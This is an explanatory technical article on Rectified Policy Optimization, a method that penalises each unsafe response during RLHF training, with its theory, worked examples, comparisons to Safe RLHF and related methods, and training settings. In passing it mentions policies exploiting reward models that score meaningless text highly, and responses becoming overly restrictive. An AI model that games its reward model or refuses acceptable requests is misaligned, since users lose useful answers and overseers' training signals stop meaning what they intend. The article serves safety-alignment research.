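# Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO): per-prompt safety constraints in RLHF

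## What RePO is, and the problem with averaging safety

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) is a method for fine-tuning language models to be helpful without being harmful. It belongs to a family of methods that score each response separately for helpfulness and harm, then train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a limit. Earlier methods apply the limit to the average harm score over many responses. RePO instead penalises each response that exceeds the limit and gives no credit for responses far below it.

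Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), a group of seven at ShanghaiTech University, SenseTime Research and Washington State University, introduced RePO in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The first version, posted in October 2024, included experiments on one model, Alpaca-7B. A February 2025 revision added a second model and renamed the problem RePO addresses from "safety interference" to "safety compensation". The final version (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

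Several other methods share RePO's name or have a similar one. The easiest to confuse with it is ReLU-based Preference Optimization, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RePO*. It also uses the function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, but applies it to the margin by which a model favours the preferred of two responses, and it has no harm score. Two more papers are titled *RePO*. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose Replay-Enhanced Policy Optimization, which reuses past responses in training on mathematics. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose Rephrasing Policy Optimization, in which a model rewrites expert solutions in its own style and learns from the result. *Reference-Guided Policy Optimization for Molecular Optimization via LLM Reasoning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different Li and Zhou) uses reference molecules to steer a model that edits molecules. *A Regret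 Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a RePO that treats human preferences as judgements of regret instead of reward. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to preference labels that are probably wrong. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles safety limits when the model of the environment is uncertain, and its experiments use a grid world with no language model.

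### Learning from human feedback

RePO changes the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Developers first train the raw model to imitate example responses to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model, π_ref.

Next they train a reward model. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit a function R(x, y) that gives response y to prompt x a score for quality. The fit follows the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

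σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split, and a large gap predicts near-unanimity.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model now counts as a policy, π, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. It writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

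E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two part. It is there because a reward model copies human judgement imperfectly, and a policy with no tether will find text that the reward model overrates. The coefficient β sets the price of straying.

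Both RePO and its main predecessor run this stage with proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token of a sampled response, PPO estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than expected, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. It also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in a single update.

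### Safe RLHF: two scores and a limit

A single quality score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer would be more helpful, but a refusal that mentions the legal risks would be less harmful. Annotators who are asked only which answer is "better" must each decide how to weigh the two. In that study, agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference.

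The data from this exercise became the first release of PKU-SafeRLHF, and Peng and colleagues used that release to train models with RePO. Annotators first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. Annotators then ranked two responses to the same prompt for helpfulness and independently for harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, larger release with 265,000 pairs on 44,600 prompts, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity.

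Dai and colleagues use these labels to train two models. They train the reward model R(x, y) on the helpfulness rankings, as in ordinary RLHF, and the cost model C(x, y) on the harmlessness rankings. A higher cost means a more harmful response.

The cost model needs something that the reward model can do without, namely a meaningful zero. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Add 100 to every reward and every predicted preference stays the same. A limit on harm, however, has to sit somewhere definite, and the safe-or-unsafe labels supply the place. Dai and colleagues imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and they set its cost to zero. A response with the label "unsafe" is then more harmful than y₀, and one with the label "safe" is less harmful. In the training loss this adds a second term to the usual comparison term:

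−log σ(s · C(x, y)), with s = +1 for a harmful response and s = −1 for a harmless one.

The term shrinks as harmful responses move above zero and harmless ones move below it. Nobody has to write y₀ down.

Zero is therefore a learned boundary, and it is accurate on the data it came from. Dai and colleagues' first cost model, which Peng and colleagues also use, put 95.62% of test responses on the correct side. It picked the more harmful of two responses only 74.47% of the time, though human annotators do not agree with each other much more often. So the sign of a cost is more reliable than its size, which matters for any method that adds costs up.

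With both models in hand, Safe RLHF poses a constrained problem. In the form that Peng and colleagues give it:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0.

PPO handles a single objective and has no direct way to respect a limit. Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. They introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and look for the policy that does best on reward minus λ times cost, while λ itself adjusts to punish any violation. Peng and colleagues call the resulting algorithm PPO-Lagrangian. It alternates between two moves. With λ fixed, PPO improves the policy on the combined score. Then the algorithm updates λ by

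ln λ′ = ln λ + α · λ · J,

where α is a step size and J is the amount by which a moving average of recent costs exceeds the limit. If the average is too high, J is positive and λ rises, so that the next policy updates weigh harm more heavily. If the average is below the limit, J is negative and λ falls, and training turns back towards helpfulness. At the settings of Dai and colleagues' first round (λ starting at 1, α = 0.01), an average cost of 5 would raise λ to about 1.05 in one update.

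Dai and colleagues see an advantage in letting the multiplier fall once the limit is met, because this keeps training from overemphasizing harmlessness. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Part of that drop came from changes the team made from the second round on, when it added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model and lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3.

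### From every response to the average

The average was not Dai and colleagues' first choice. Their paper begins the reinforcement-learning stage with a different problem, which is to maximise expected reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the policy gives.

They describe this as their primary goal. They then observe that guaranteeing the safety of all potential responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, so they replace the condition with one on the expected cost, which has the same form as the reward objective and can be estimated by sampling. They call the new problem a surrogate. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise states that Safe RLHF and its successors relax the per-response problem because it is hard to solve with neural networks.

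Peng and colleagues name the two conditions. A policy is *expected safe* if

E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

with the average running over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. It is *critically safe* if

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for all prompts x in the dataset and all responses y that the policy can give.

Critical safety implies expected safety, because the average of numbers at or below zero is also at or below zero. The reverse is not true, which is the problem RePO is meant to address.

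Critical safety is the constraint that Dai and colleagues first wrote down in the Safe RLHF paper and then gave up. Peng and colleagues present it as a stricter alternative to Safe RLHF's constraint, but RePO is better described as a new approach to the original problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) interpret the history the same way in *SafeDPO*. They say that they "revisit the original safety alignment objective", and their conference slides start from a hard constraint. However, they transform the preference data to reflect safety and train on it directly, without a reinforcement-learning loop.

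### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging using two prompts. Suppose the policy's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to the other has a cost of 5. The average is (−10 + 5) / 2 = −2.5, which is below zero, so the policy is safe in expectation even though the second response is unsafe. They call this effect, in which a very safe response offsets an unsafe one, safety compensation.

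A policy can pass with fewer than half of its responses safe. If every safe response costs −10 and every unsafe one costs 5, the average reaches zero when only a third of the responses are safe. Tightening the limit only partly helps. At Dai and colleagues' later limit of −3, a pair with one response of each kind fails because it averages −2.5, but the policy can pass again by lowering the cost of the safe response from −10 to −11 without changing the unsafe one.

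PPO-Lagrangian's combined score subtracts λ for each unit of cost, whichever response it comes from. Lowering one response's cost from 5 to 0 makes the response safe, but it raises the score by the same 5λ as lowering another's from −5 to −10, which changes nothing a user would care about. If the second change is easier to learn, because the prompt is plainly dangerous and a firmer refusal is always available, training will tend to produce it.

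Because the average of −2.5 is below the limit, the multiplier λ then falls from 1 to about 0.975 at the settings above, which weakens the pressure on a response that is still unsafe. The first version of the paper called this a "safety delusion". Once the overall constraint is satisfied, training prioritizes reward, and the number of unsafe responses can rise. Peng and colleagues report seeing this in their own training runs. One model they trained with PPO-Lagrangian answered questions about crime fairly safely, but when asked about posting prank police videos on YouTube, it failed to point out that doing so can harm people and may be illegal.

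Peng and colleagues attribute two harms to compensation. The first is that some responses stay unsafe, which the example shows the constraint permits. The second, also stated in the abstract of the final version, is that some responses become "overly restrictive". The reasoning is that a policy that relies on very negative costs to offset its unsafe responses gets them by being more cautious than safety requires on prompts where its answers were already acceptable. This makes those answers less helpful without making anyone safer.

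This second charge is weaker. A cost of −10 means that the response scores as low in harm, and a harmless response can also be useful. The example shows that over-restriction could offset unsafe responses in the average, but whether it does so in practice has to be measured. Constraining every response also doesn't guarantee against excess caution. Kim and colleagues start from such a constraint in SafeDPO and report near-perfect safety, but they list conservativeness as a drawback. RePO does remove one incentive to over-restrict. It replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so making an already safe response safer brings no benefit.

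RePO is only one alternative to constraining average safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two others, HC-RLHF and RAD. HC-RLHF replaces the expectation with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, while RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of its mean. Critical safety is the strictest of these conditions because it allows no unsafe responses at all, and Peng and colleagues call the resulting problem "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)" to solve as it stands.

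## The rectified objective and what its theorem proves

Critical safety is a condition on every response, but reinforcement learning works with averages. Peng and colleagues bridge the gap with the rectified cost, {C}+ = max(C, 0), which equals the cost of an unsafe response and is zero for a safe one. They replace the constrained problem with

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(x, y)] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · E[{C(x, y)}+].

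The first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective with its sign flipped, because the policy now minimises the objective. The third is the penalty weight λ times the average rectified cost. Theorem 1, the paper's only theorem, states that this problem is equivalent to maximising the RLHF objective under the critical safety constraint.

### The proof of Theorem 1

The proof uses the fact that a cost is at or below zero exactly when its rectified version, {C}+, equals zero. Critical safety therefore means that {C}+ = 0 for every response the policy can give.

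This long list of conditions can be replaced by one, E[{C}+] = 0. Rectified costs are never negative, so they average zero only if they are zero for every response the policy can give. The condition is therefore equivalent to critical safety. Plain costs can be negative, so −10 and 5 can pass as safe on average.

For a given policy, if the average rectified cost is even slightly positive, increasing λ always increases the expression, so its maximum over λ is infinite. If the average is zero, the penalty is zero for every λ, and only the RLHF terms remain. Therefore, as long as some policy never gives an unsafe response, minimizing over policies yields the safe policy that does best on the RLHF terms.

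Only the averaging step depends on the rectifier. The argument about λ also applies to Safe RLHF's constraint on E[C]. The proof requires only a penalty that is positive on unsafe responses and zero on safe ones, so it would also work with the square of {C}+ or a fixed penalty of 1 for each unsafe response. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer max(C, 0) to these alternatives. It also doesn't show that any training procedure will reach the solution.

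### Where the idea comes from

Peng and colleagues take the rectified form from *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022). Three of its four authors, Hengquan Guo, Xin Liu and Honghao Wei, also worked on RePO. In the 2022 paper's setting, which has no language model, a learner makes a decision x_t in each round t and then finds out its loss and the value of a constraint function g_t(x_t), which should be at most zero.

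Earlier work mostly judged the learner by the sum of the g_t(x_t), so caution in one round could offset a violation in another. Guo and colleagues give the example of −1000 followed by a thousand 1s. The running total never rises above zero, yet the learner violates the constraint in every round but the first. If each term is rectified before summing, the total is 1000. *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) credits this stricter measure to Yuan and Lamperski in 2018. Safety compensation is the same problem, except that the offsetting happens across prompts instead of rounds.

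Guo and colleagues' algorithm, RECOO, rectifies in two places. When it chooses a decision, it penalises only the positive part of the constraint function. When it updates the penalty, it adds only violations and imposes a minimum that rises as √t. They explain that an ordinary multiplier can fall to zero, after which the algorithm may take "very aggressive decisions" and violate the constraint badly.

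When the constraint is the same in every round, they prove that total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of rounds T, while the extra loss compared with the best fixed decision grows only as √T. This guarantee does not apply to RePO because it assumes convex losses and constraints, and a language model's reward and cost are not convex in its parameters. It also relies on a penalty that grows without limit, whereas RePO caps λ in practice. Peng and colleagues prove no comparable bound for RePO.

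### Slater's condition and the growing penalty

PPO-Lagrangian moves λ up and down, and λ is meant to settle at a value where the best policy for the combined score also solves the constrained problem. The theory behind this search relies on strong duality, which means that minimizing over policies and maximizing over λ give the same result in either order.

Proofs of strong duality in convex problems usually rely on Slater's condition, which requires that some solution satisfy the constraint by a margin. In Guo and colleagues' setting, there must be a decision x and a number ε > 0 with g_t(x) ≤ −ε in every round. Safe RLHF's constraint can easily satisfy the equivalent condition. For example, a policy that refuses every prompt might have an average cost of −5, below the limit of zero.

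The rectified constraint, E[{C}+] ≤ 0, can never satisfy Slater's condition, which requires a policy that brings the left side strictly below zero. The left side is an average of numbers that are never negative, so even the most cautious policy can only bring it to exactly zero. Peng and colleagues put this more mildly, writing that strict constraints "do not necessarily satisfy Slater's condition" and that strong duality is therefore very likely to fail. This was one of their main reasons for designing a new algorithm.

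They accordingly treat λ as a penalty that accumulates. After each policy update, the theoretical version of RePO sets

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + α_t · E[{C(x, y)}+],

where α_t is a step size. The added term is positive while unsafe responses remain and zero otherwise, so λ never falls. A Lagrange multiplier would fall again once the policy had slack, but here slack does not exist.

### A worked example

A small example, which is not from Peng and colleagues' paper, shows how the two kinds of λ behave. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, and the reference model gives each of them a probability of one third:

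- A, a cautious answer, has R = 1 and C = −2.
- B, a useful and safe answer, has R = 2 and C = −0.5.
- U, an unsafe answer, has R = 3 and C = 1.

For a fixed score, the policy that maximises the average score minus β · KL has an exact formula, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also uses:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(score / β).

The score is R − λC with the plain cost and R − λ{C}+ with the rectified cost. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, each response's share is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all three responses. For the rectified cost with λ = 10, the scores are 1, 2 and 3 − 10 = −7. Their exponentials are 2.718, 7.389 and 0.0009, so the shares are about 27%, 73% and 0.01%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

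| Cost term | λ | A | B | U (unsafe) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 2.58 |
| Plain | 0.32 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 2.33 |
| Plain | 2 | 87% | 12% | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| Plain | 3.77 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| Rectified | 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |
| Rectified | 10 | 27% | 73% | 0.01% | 1.73 |

The reference model gives unsafe responses a third of the time, but its average cost is −0.5, so it already meets a constraint that the average cost be at most zero. Training under this constraint increases reward by letting the average cost rise to zero, where the multiplier settles near 0.32 and about 51% of responses are unsafe.

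The rectified penalty does much better at λ = 10, but it is weaker than the plain cost at the same λ. At λ = 2, it leaves 21% of responses unsafe, compared with 1.6% for the plain cost. The plain cost lowers U's score by 2 and raises A's by 4, a relative shift of 6, whereas rectification removes the bonus for A and leaves a shift of 2. Under PPO-Lagrangian, however, the plain cost's multiplier would fall back towards 0.32, because the average cost at λ = 2 is about −1.8. RePO is safer in this example because its λ does not come down.

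Rectification makes the responses more helpful for the same unsafe share. A plain cost with a fixed weight of 3.77 would also give an unsafe share of 0.01%, but 99% of the responses would then be A, the least useful answer. Peng and colleagues attribute this over-restriction to averaging, although here it comes from keeping the weight on the plain cost high, not from the solution to the average constraint. With the rectified cost, the safe answers keep the proportions that their rewards alone would give them, and B is the most common.

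The example also qualifies the point about duality. As λ grows, the optimum of the penalised problem approaches that of the constrained problem, so no gap remains in the limit, but no finite λ reaches the constrained optimum. Without the KL term, any λ above 1 would make B the best response and the policy would never choose U. But the KL term's pull towards the reference model grows without bound as U's probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy always gives U some probability.

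### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is correct, but it describes a problem that no ordinary language model can solve. The limits below follow directly from the definitions and the formula above, but Peng and colleagues do not derive them.

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Every string of tokens up to the length limit therefore has some probability, including every unsafe one. The critical constraint forbids any probability on unsafe responses, so if even one exists, no softmax policy satisfies the constraint, and the inner maximum in the rectified problem is infinite for all of them. In that case, the theorem equates two problems that both lack a solution. Peng and colleagues state a more modest aim than the theorem's, asking whether safety is possible for "nearly all prompt-response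 pairs".

At any finite λ, the unsafe probability that remains depends on how far each cost is above zero. If U's cost were 0.1 instead of 1, the penalty at λ = 10 would be only 1, and U would keep 42% of the probability. Since the penalty shrinks with the cost, no single λ guarantees a low unsafe share if costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. This may be tolerable, because the cost model is most likely to misjudge borderline responses. But RePO controls total excess harm more directly than the number of unsafe responses, and critical safety is about that number.

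RePO also uses a single λ for all prompts. Two responses with costs of 5 and 0 have the same average rectified cost as two responses with costs of 2.5 each. RePO therefore stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but reducing a violation on one prompt can still offset an increase on another. With the same λ everywhere, unsafe responses keep a larger share on prompts where they have a high reward. If U had a reward of 8 instead of 3, its share at λ = 10 would be 1.3% instead of 0.01%. A separate weight for each prompt could rise where violations persist, but learning it would require repeated samples of the same prompt.

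Both of these problems shrink as λ grows, and disappear in the limit that the theorem describes.

### Other ways to replace the average

SafeDPO starts from the same hard constraint and solves it in closed form. Kim and colleagues give every unsafe response a reward of −∞ and leave the rewards of safe responses unchanged. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the formula from the worked example then gives unsafe responses no probability and divides all of it among the safe ones in proportion to π_ref · exp(R/β). In the example, A gets 27% and B gets 73%, which is the limit that RePO approaches as λ grows.

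The solution requires at least one safe response to each prompt. Kim and colleagues assume that for every prompt the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some δ > 0. They consider this assumption mild because a safe refusal is always possible. RePO's theorem likewise requires a critically safe policy to exist, although Peng and colleagues do not state this as an assumption.

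Kim and colleagues also work out what a finite penalty achieves. They subtract a flat amount K from the reward of every unsafe response, and show that the unsafe probability on each prompt is at most ε if

K ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β · log((1 − δ)/δ) + β · log((1 − ε)/ε),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. Cutting the unsafe share tenfold costs only about 2.3β more. With the numbers from the example, an unsafe share of 0.01% calls for a K of about 10.5. This bound applies to RePO only if λ times the smallest positive cost reaches K, which again makes barely unsafe responses the difficult case.

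Kim and colleagues train the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Under the altered rewards, a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one. They therefore swap the labels whenever annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, discard pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and keep the other pairs unchanged. They prove that training on these pairs has the same objective as training on preferences drawn from the altered rewards. Because their trained models use softmax, they can only approach the solution, which gives unsafe responses zero probability.

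A method with a formula much closer to RePO's turns out to have a different constraint. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0),

where d is the limit and λ is fixed. They rectify the average, while RePO averages the rectified costs. For costs of −10 and 5 with a limit of zero, their penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0, and RePO's is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 before multiplying by λ. Safety compensation therefore remains. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample. They argue that the latter would require a worst-case constraint and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". RePO's objective is a counterexample, since it penalises each violation without having to find the largest. Pandit and colleagues even use a penalty of this kind themselves when they choose among several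 candidate responses after training.

Unlike Peng and colleagues' theorem, theirs gives a guarantee at a finite λ. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, they claim that λ ≥ R_max/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. Their proof assumes that a policy that meets the constraint scores at least zero, which may not be true if rewards can be negative, but doubling the required λ fixes the proof.

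A similar argument bounds the average rectified cost in RePO. The best policy at weight λ must score at least as well as the best critically safe policy, so its average rectified cost is at most G/λ, where G is how much the RLHF objective loses when the critical constraint is imposed. In the worked example, G is about 1.09, which gives a bound of 0.11 at λ = 10, while the true value is about 0.0001. The bound is loose, but it shows that a large finite λ limits total excess harm, though it cannot remove it.

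*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD compares the costs of the trained policy and the reference policy at each quantile, such as median with median and the worst 1% with the worst 1%. Ideally the trained policy has a lower cost at every quantile. The constraint used in training is weaker. It requires the cost reductions to add up to at least a target κ and ignores quantiles where the trained policy has a higher cost.

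Lower costs on safe responses can therefore again compensate for higher costs on unsafe ones. Suppose the reference policy's costs are 0 and 5, equally often, and the trained policy's are −25 and 6. The improvement is 25 over half the distribution, or 12.5 in total, which passes the target of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues use, even though the unsafe response's cost has risen from 5 to 6. Their proof that meeting the target lowers risk by at least κ applies only if no quantile gets worse, and they report that such reversals typically approach zero near the end of training.

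RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs, and the weighting seems to matter. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, using the RAD paper's cost model as the judge, 97% of responses were safe when all the weight was on the worst costs and 92% were safe when the weights were equal. The figure for Safe RLHF was 93%.

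## The training algorithm, step by step

The rectified objective averages over every response the policy might give, so RePO can't compute it exactly and instead estimates it from batches of responses. Peng and colleagues used batches of 128 to train Alpaca-7B. Of the six models involved, the reference, reward and cost models stay frozen. Training updates the policy and two critics, which predict how much reward or cost is still to come in a partly written response.

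The paper's Algorithm 1 repeats this loop:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and have the current policy write a response to each.
2. Score every response with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Convert the two scores into a reward and a cost for each token.
4. Use the critics to estimate how much better or worse things went than expected.
5. Split the batch into safe responses (C ≤ 0) and unsafe ones (C > 0).
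6. Update the policy, with a different objective for each part.
7. Raise λ in proportion to the average rectified cost.
8. Update both critics.

### From whole responses to tokens

The reward and cost models score finished responses, whereas PPO adjusts the probabilities of single tokens. Peng and colleagues attach the whole score to the last token and spread only the KL term over the others. For token a_h in a response of H tokens,

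r_h = R(x, y) · 1(h = H) − β · log(π(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h)),

c_h = C(x, y) · 1(h = H) + β · log(π(a_h|s_h) / π_ref(a_h|s_h)),

where s_h is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and 1(h = H) equals 1 for the last token and 0 for all others. The KL term has opposite signs because training raises reward and lowers cost, and drifting from the reference model should count against the policy in both.

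Safe RLHF uses the same scheme but puts only half of β into each formula. It uses β = 0.1 and RePO uses 0.05, so the pull towards the reference model starts out about equally strong in both methods.

The score is given only at the last token, so the algorithm uses critics to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it. At each token, the algorithm compares the critic's prediction with what followed, then combines these differences into the token's advantage, Â_h, using a standard formula called generalized advantage estimation. A positive reward advantage means the response turned out more helpful than predicted, and a positive cost advantage means it turned out more harmful. The examples below treat a whole response as one step and ignore the KL term, so the advantage is the final score minus the critic's prediction.

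Each advantage then enters PPO's clipped objective. For reward it is

L_r = μ_r · average over tokens of min(ω_h · Â_h, clip(ω_h, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_h),

where ω_h is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one and ε sets the width of the clipping band. L_c has the same form with the cost advantage and its own scale, μ_c. Peng and colleagues introduce the two scales to keep the policy from overfitting to the reward and cost models, which can otherwise give high scores to meaningless text.

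### Why the batch is split

Peng and colleagues point out that the algorithm cannot rectify L_c with max(·, 0) the way the objective rectifies C, because an advantage is relative to the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 8 and the response has a cost of 5. The advantage is −3, which would be rectified to zero, so an unsafe response would escape the penalty. If the critic predicts −10 and the response has a cost of −2, the advantage is 8, and a safe response would be penalized.

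The algorithm therefore checks the sign of C itself. Safe responses contribute only their reward objective:

L_safe = sum over safe responses of L_r.

Unsafe responses contribute a mix of reward and cost:

L_unsafe = 1/(1 + λ) · sum over unsafe responses of (L_r − λ · L_c).

The algorithm adds the safe and unsafe parts, divides by the number of responses in the batch, and updates the policy's parameters by gradient ascent. Peng and colleagues divide the unsafe part by 1 + λ to keep it on the same scale as the safe part. Dai and colleagues use the same factor, but they apply it and the cost term to every response.

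### A batch of four responses

In a batch with costs of −10, −2, 1 and 5, the first two responses are safe, so only their helpfulness counts. The other two are unsafe, and if λ is 1, each has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) = 0.5 on its reward objective and λ/(1 + λ) = 0.5 on its cost objective.

After the policy update, λ grows as in the theoretical version, but with the batch average and a cap:

λ′ = min(λ + α · average of {C}+, λ_max).

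The rectified costs are 0, 0, 1 and 5, which average 1.5. With the step size α = 0.1 that Peng and colleagues used for Alpaca-7B, λ rises from 1 to 1.15, so cost counts slightly more for unsafe responses in the next batch.

The plain average is (−10 − 2 + 1 + 5)/4 = −1.5, so a method with an average constraint would lower λ instead of raising it. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives the usual rule as λ′ = max(λ + η(J − d), 0), where J is the average cost, d the limit and η the step size. With d = 0 and η = 0.1, λ would fall from 1 to 0.85, although half of the responses are unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian would also lower its multiplier once batches like this had brought its moving average below zero.

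### The cap on λ

λ rises fastest early in training, when the policy is least safe. Alpaca-7B's average cost before training was 6.24 on the test prompts, and the average rectified cost can't be lower than the plain average. On similar training prompts, λ would therefore rise by at least 0.62 per batch at first. If the policy did not improve, λ would go from 1 to 15 within 23 batches.

Peng and colleagues set λ_max because they found that λ would be hard to control if it grew too fast. By their theorem, the value of λ does not affect the optimal policy once the policy is critically safe. Ordinary multipliers pose a similar difficulty, according to OmniSafe, because a starting value or step size that is too large can lead to low reward, and one that is too small can lead to violations.

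Once λ reaches the cap, RePO's penalty weight is fixed. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed weight from the start. In practice they choose a moderate value instead of the one their guarantee requires, and they report that this was enough to keep safety high.

When λ is at its cap of 15, an unsafe response has a weight of 1/16 (about 0.06) on its reward objective and 15/16 (about 0.94) on its cost objective. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the cost weight below 1 for any λ, so removing the cap would add little to the penalty. It would mainly take away the small weight that helpfulness still has on unsafe responses.

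### Settings for the two models

Peng and colleagues trained two starting models. Alpaca-7B is a 7-billion-parameter model that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, a collection of 52,000 instructions with example responses. Llama3.2-3B is a smaller model from Meta, which Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned on the same dataset for three epochs. The February 2025 revision lists these settings for RePO:

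| Setting | Alpaca-7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of λ | 1 to 15 | 1 to 80 |
| Step size for λ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Reward scale, μ_r | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cost scale, μ_c | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| KL coefficient, β | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate of the critics | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PTX coefficient | 8 | 20 |

Both runs lasted one epoch on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Responses could be up to 512 tokens long, and a sampling temperature of 1.2 made them more varied. The same 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models from Safe RLHF scored the responses in both runs. For the smaller model's critics, the team trained two 3-billion-parameter preference models on PKU-SafeRLHF. Of these two, the cost model correctly classified 85.99% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

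On an unsafe response, the weight on cost relative to reward is λ · μ_c/μ_r, which is 10λ for Alpaca-7B and 20λ for Llama3.2-3B. This ratio runs from 10 to 150 for the first model and from 20 to 1,600 for the second. Even at the lowest setting, λ = 1, a point of cost counts for at least ten points of reward, so the method is far more cautious than an equal balance between helpfulness and harm.

The PTX (pretraining) coefficient scales a loss term that does not appear in Algorithm 1. The idea comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where early RLHF experiments made models worse at public language benchmarks such as the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. The remedy was to mix pretraining text into the PPO updates, so that the model kept training on next-word prediction while it learned from the reward model. Dai and colleagues had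 no access to their model's pretraining data and used the Alpaca dataset instead. Both of RePO's starting models had already been trained on that dataset, so a PTX loss on it helps keep them close to their original behaviour, as the KL term does.

### Where practice departs from the objective

Algorithm 1 does not follow the gradient of the rectified objective exactly, even with unlimited data. The consequences below are deduced from its formulas, not from experiments.

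The largest difference is in the cost signal. The cost critic learns to predict the raw cost C, not {C}+, and safe responses have no cost term. A more direct implementation would rectify each cost before computing advantages. It would attach {C}+ to the last token, train the critic on that, and apply the resulting advantage to every response, so no split would be necessary. The argument against rectifying advantages does not rule this out.

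Suppose the policy nearly always gives unsafe answers to a dangerous prompt, so a critic would predict about 8 for both the raw and the rectified cost. The table shows the cost term's contribution, −λ/(1 + λ) times the advantage, at λ = 1. A positive contribution makes the response more likely.

| Response | PPO-Lagrangian | RePO | Critic trained on {C}+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, C = −10 | +9 | 0 | +4 |
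| Milder unsafe answer, C = 5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Worse unsafe answer, C = 12 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

All three methods make the milder unsafe answer more likely because it is less harmful than the critic predicted, and reinforcement learning normally favours answers that do better than predicted. But the other two methods favour the refusal more, while RePO gives it no credit, even at λ = 15, where RePO's push towards the milder unsafe answer grows to about 2.8. If the reward model also rates the refusal below expectation, the refusal's own update makes it less likely, and it gains probability only when the policy moves away from worse answers.

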